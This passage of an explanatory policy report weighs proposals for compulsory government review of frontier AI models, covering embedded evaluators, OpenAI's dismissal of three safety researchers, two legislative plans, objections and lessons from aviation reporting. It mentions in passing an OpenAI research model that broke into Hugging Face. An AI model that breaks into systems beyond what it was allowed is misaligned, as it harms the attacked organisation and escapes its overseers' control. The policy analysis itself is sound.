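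Embedded evaluators get access much earlier than the government does under EO 14409, and they publish more than CAISI does. But they have no power over a developer that doesn't invite them, and they can't stop a release. A company that dislikes the results can also let the agreement expire. Transluce's pilot, for example, lasts six weeks.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators depend on employees who know where to look and feel free to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports both sides for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

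OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required "a high degree of trust". It did not say what information they had mishandled.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that the company's messages about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

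Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company that invites evaluators in still needs rules about what its staff give them, and someone can break those rules with good intentions. OpenAI also signed a new agreement with METR five weeks after announcing the firings, which would be odd if it wanted to shut METR out. But OpenAI has not published the evidence for its account. Whoever is right, the firings could make its remaining employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

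A law could reduce the risk to employees by naming the evaluators they may talk to and forbidding the company to punish employees for answering questions truthfully. Employees would still have to follow rules on storing and sending secret material, but they would not have to guess which conversations might get them fired.

### Two proposals for compulsory review

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and already handles nuclear secrets. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. They could not release an advanced model unless they complied.

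Amodei's plan is an outline for legislation, published on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its requirements would start earlier than those in the senators' bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or private organizations they license, would test the models for biology, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and other national security risks. Every frontier developer would also have to admit embedded evaluators.

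| | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, as introduced | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Training, internal use or release of a new frontier model |
| Reviewer | Department of Energy | Government agencies or licensed private testers, along with embedded evaluators |
| Waiting period | No fixed period, but no release until the developer complies | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one |
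| Sanction | A fine of at least $1 million a day | The government can block a release, training run or internal use |

The waiting period comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Axios. It is meant to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them. A developer that finished a much stronger model on March 1 could not use it to write the training code for its next model until May or June, and reviewers could use that time to look for problems. Anthropic has voluntarily begun waiting 14 days and has delayed training its next model from November to January.

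A developer that voluntarily delays like this falls behind competitors that don't wait. Amodei argues that one company that isn't careful could endanger everyone, even if all the others are. A law requiring the delay would remove the disadvantage of waiting, at least among the developers it covers.

The senators' bill would be easier to enforce, because counting computing operations is simpler than deciding whether a model has "significantly greater capabilities". But it requires a developer to take part in testing without setting a standard that the model must pass. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and Congress would then decide whether to let officials reject a model. The ban also applies only to release, so OpenAI's research model could have broken into Hugging Face without violating it, though the department could have demanded information about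 the model beforehand.

Amodei's outline would cover that model from the start of training. How often the government could block a model depends on the threshold. In a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained, Anthropic proposed blocking only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. California uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. These thresholds suit a forecast better than an incident report, since a reviewer can act before anyone dies. But a developer and a regulator could argue for months about whether a model that can break into a company network threatens $1 billion in damage.

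Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the federal rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both ideas but doubts that Anthropic's own standards are high enough.

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation of AI. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate.

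### The case against compulsion

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself, often by adding costs that only large companies can afford. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks has also argued that safety is the developers' responsibility and that fear of AI "is becoming a panic".

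Some people who want regulation share the first worry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition can make companies careless, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that no regulation is necessary but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

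Anthropic's interest in the plan is a reason to read each provision closely. Mandatory testing has fixed costs, which would hurt a new competitor more than Anthropic. Congress could limit that harm by exempting small models and paying for tests from public funds. The high threshold for blocking a model would benefit every large developer. The waiting period, however, falls first on whoever has the strongest model and gives the others time to catch up. Companies can also capture voluntary systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft of the White House's unpublished framework, while some smaller companies never saw it.

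The government may also lack the experts to do this work. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, has built demanding tests, but it needed five months to build a single practice network. A US agency would need specialists in biology and model training as well as hacking, and AI companies can pay them far more. Cohen stressed to Stanton the need for expertise "that is not owned by AI companies".

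Private testers could do some of the reviewing. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But a tester that depends on developers for access or fees has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A tester that works inside several companies is also a valuable target. If it had employee-like access at every major developer, an attacker who broke in might get sensitive information from all of them. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

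Without enough experts, the agency would fall behind on reviews, and Congress would have to decide what happens when it misses a deadline. If the model could go ahead automatically, budget cuts would lead to models being approved without a finished review. If it had to wait, the same cuts would block models even though Congress never voted to ban them. Delay is also harmful when the model is useful for defense. A 90-day hold on release could leave hospitals searching for flaws with an older model while foreign attackers used a newer one. Amodei's proposed wait would do less harm of this kind because it would restrict only a model's use in building other models.

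Political misuse is harder to prevent. An official who can block a model could use that power to punish a company that criticizes the president or to help a donor's company. June's export controls showed how little warning a developer might get, and that the government can already do something similar without a law designed for it. Amodei wants a defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which would give a developer more protection than Anthropic had in June. A classified test like the NSA's would weaken that protection because, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out, the public can't comment on the criteria.

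### What aviation shows about candor

The last objection is that developers will stop talking openly to anyone who can shut them down. A developer that now shows CAISI an odd test result might hand over only what the law requires. Its engineers might put less in their reports or discuss less in writing.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. The crew reported the mistake to United, which warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

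The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a confidential reporting program. Pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details before it publishes a report or warns the industry. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, but not for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

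None of this replaced compulsory review. The FAA must still certify a new aircraft design, and it can ground a plane that turns out to be unsafe. Pilots have kept sending reports to NASA all the same. People may still report candidly when they could be punished, if they can report to someone who can't punish them and the law limits what the authorities may do with the report.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares testing AI models to testing aircraft. The comparison has limits when it comes to encouraging candid reports. NASA can hide who sent a report because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a description of an unusual capability might identify the developer even without its name. NASA's reporting program for pilots also protects individuals more than companies. The closest equivalent in AI would be a confidential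 channel that lets employees report a missed alarm without asking their employer's permission.

Certification didn't make manufacturers candid, either. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software involved. The FAA could demand evidence, but that didn't help because it relied on Boeing to explain what the evidence meant. Its power to stop the plane from flying did help, but only after the crashes, when it grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

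An AI version of this arrangement would need one body to receive confidential reports and another to approve or block models. The second body could investigate a problem reported to the first, but would have to find its own evidence. CAISI has the technical knowledge for the first role and no power to restrict a model. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which shut down Anthropic's models in June, so developers might not trust CAISI to keep their reports from the rest of the department.
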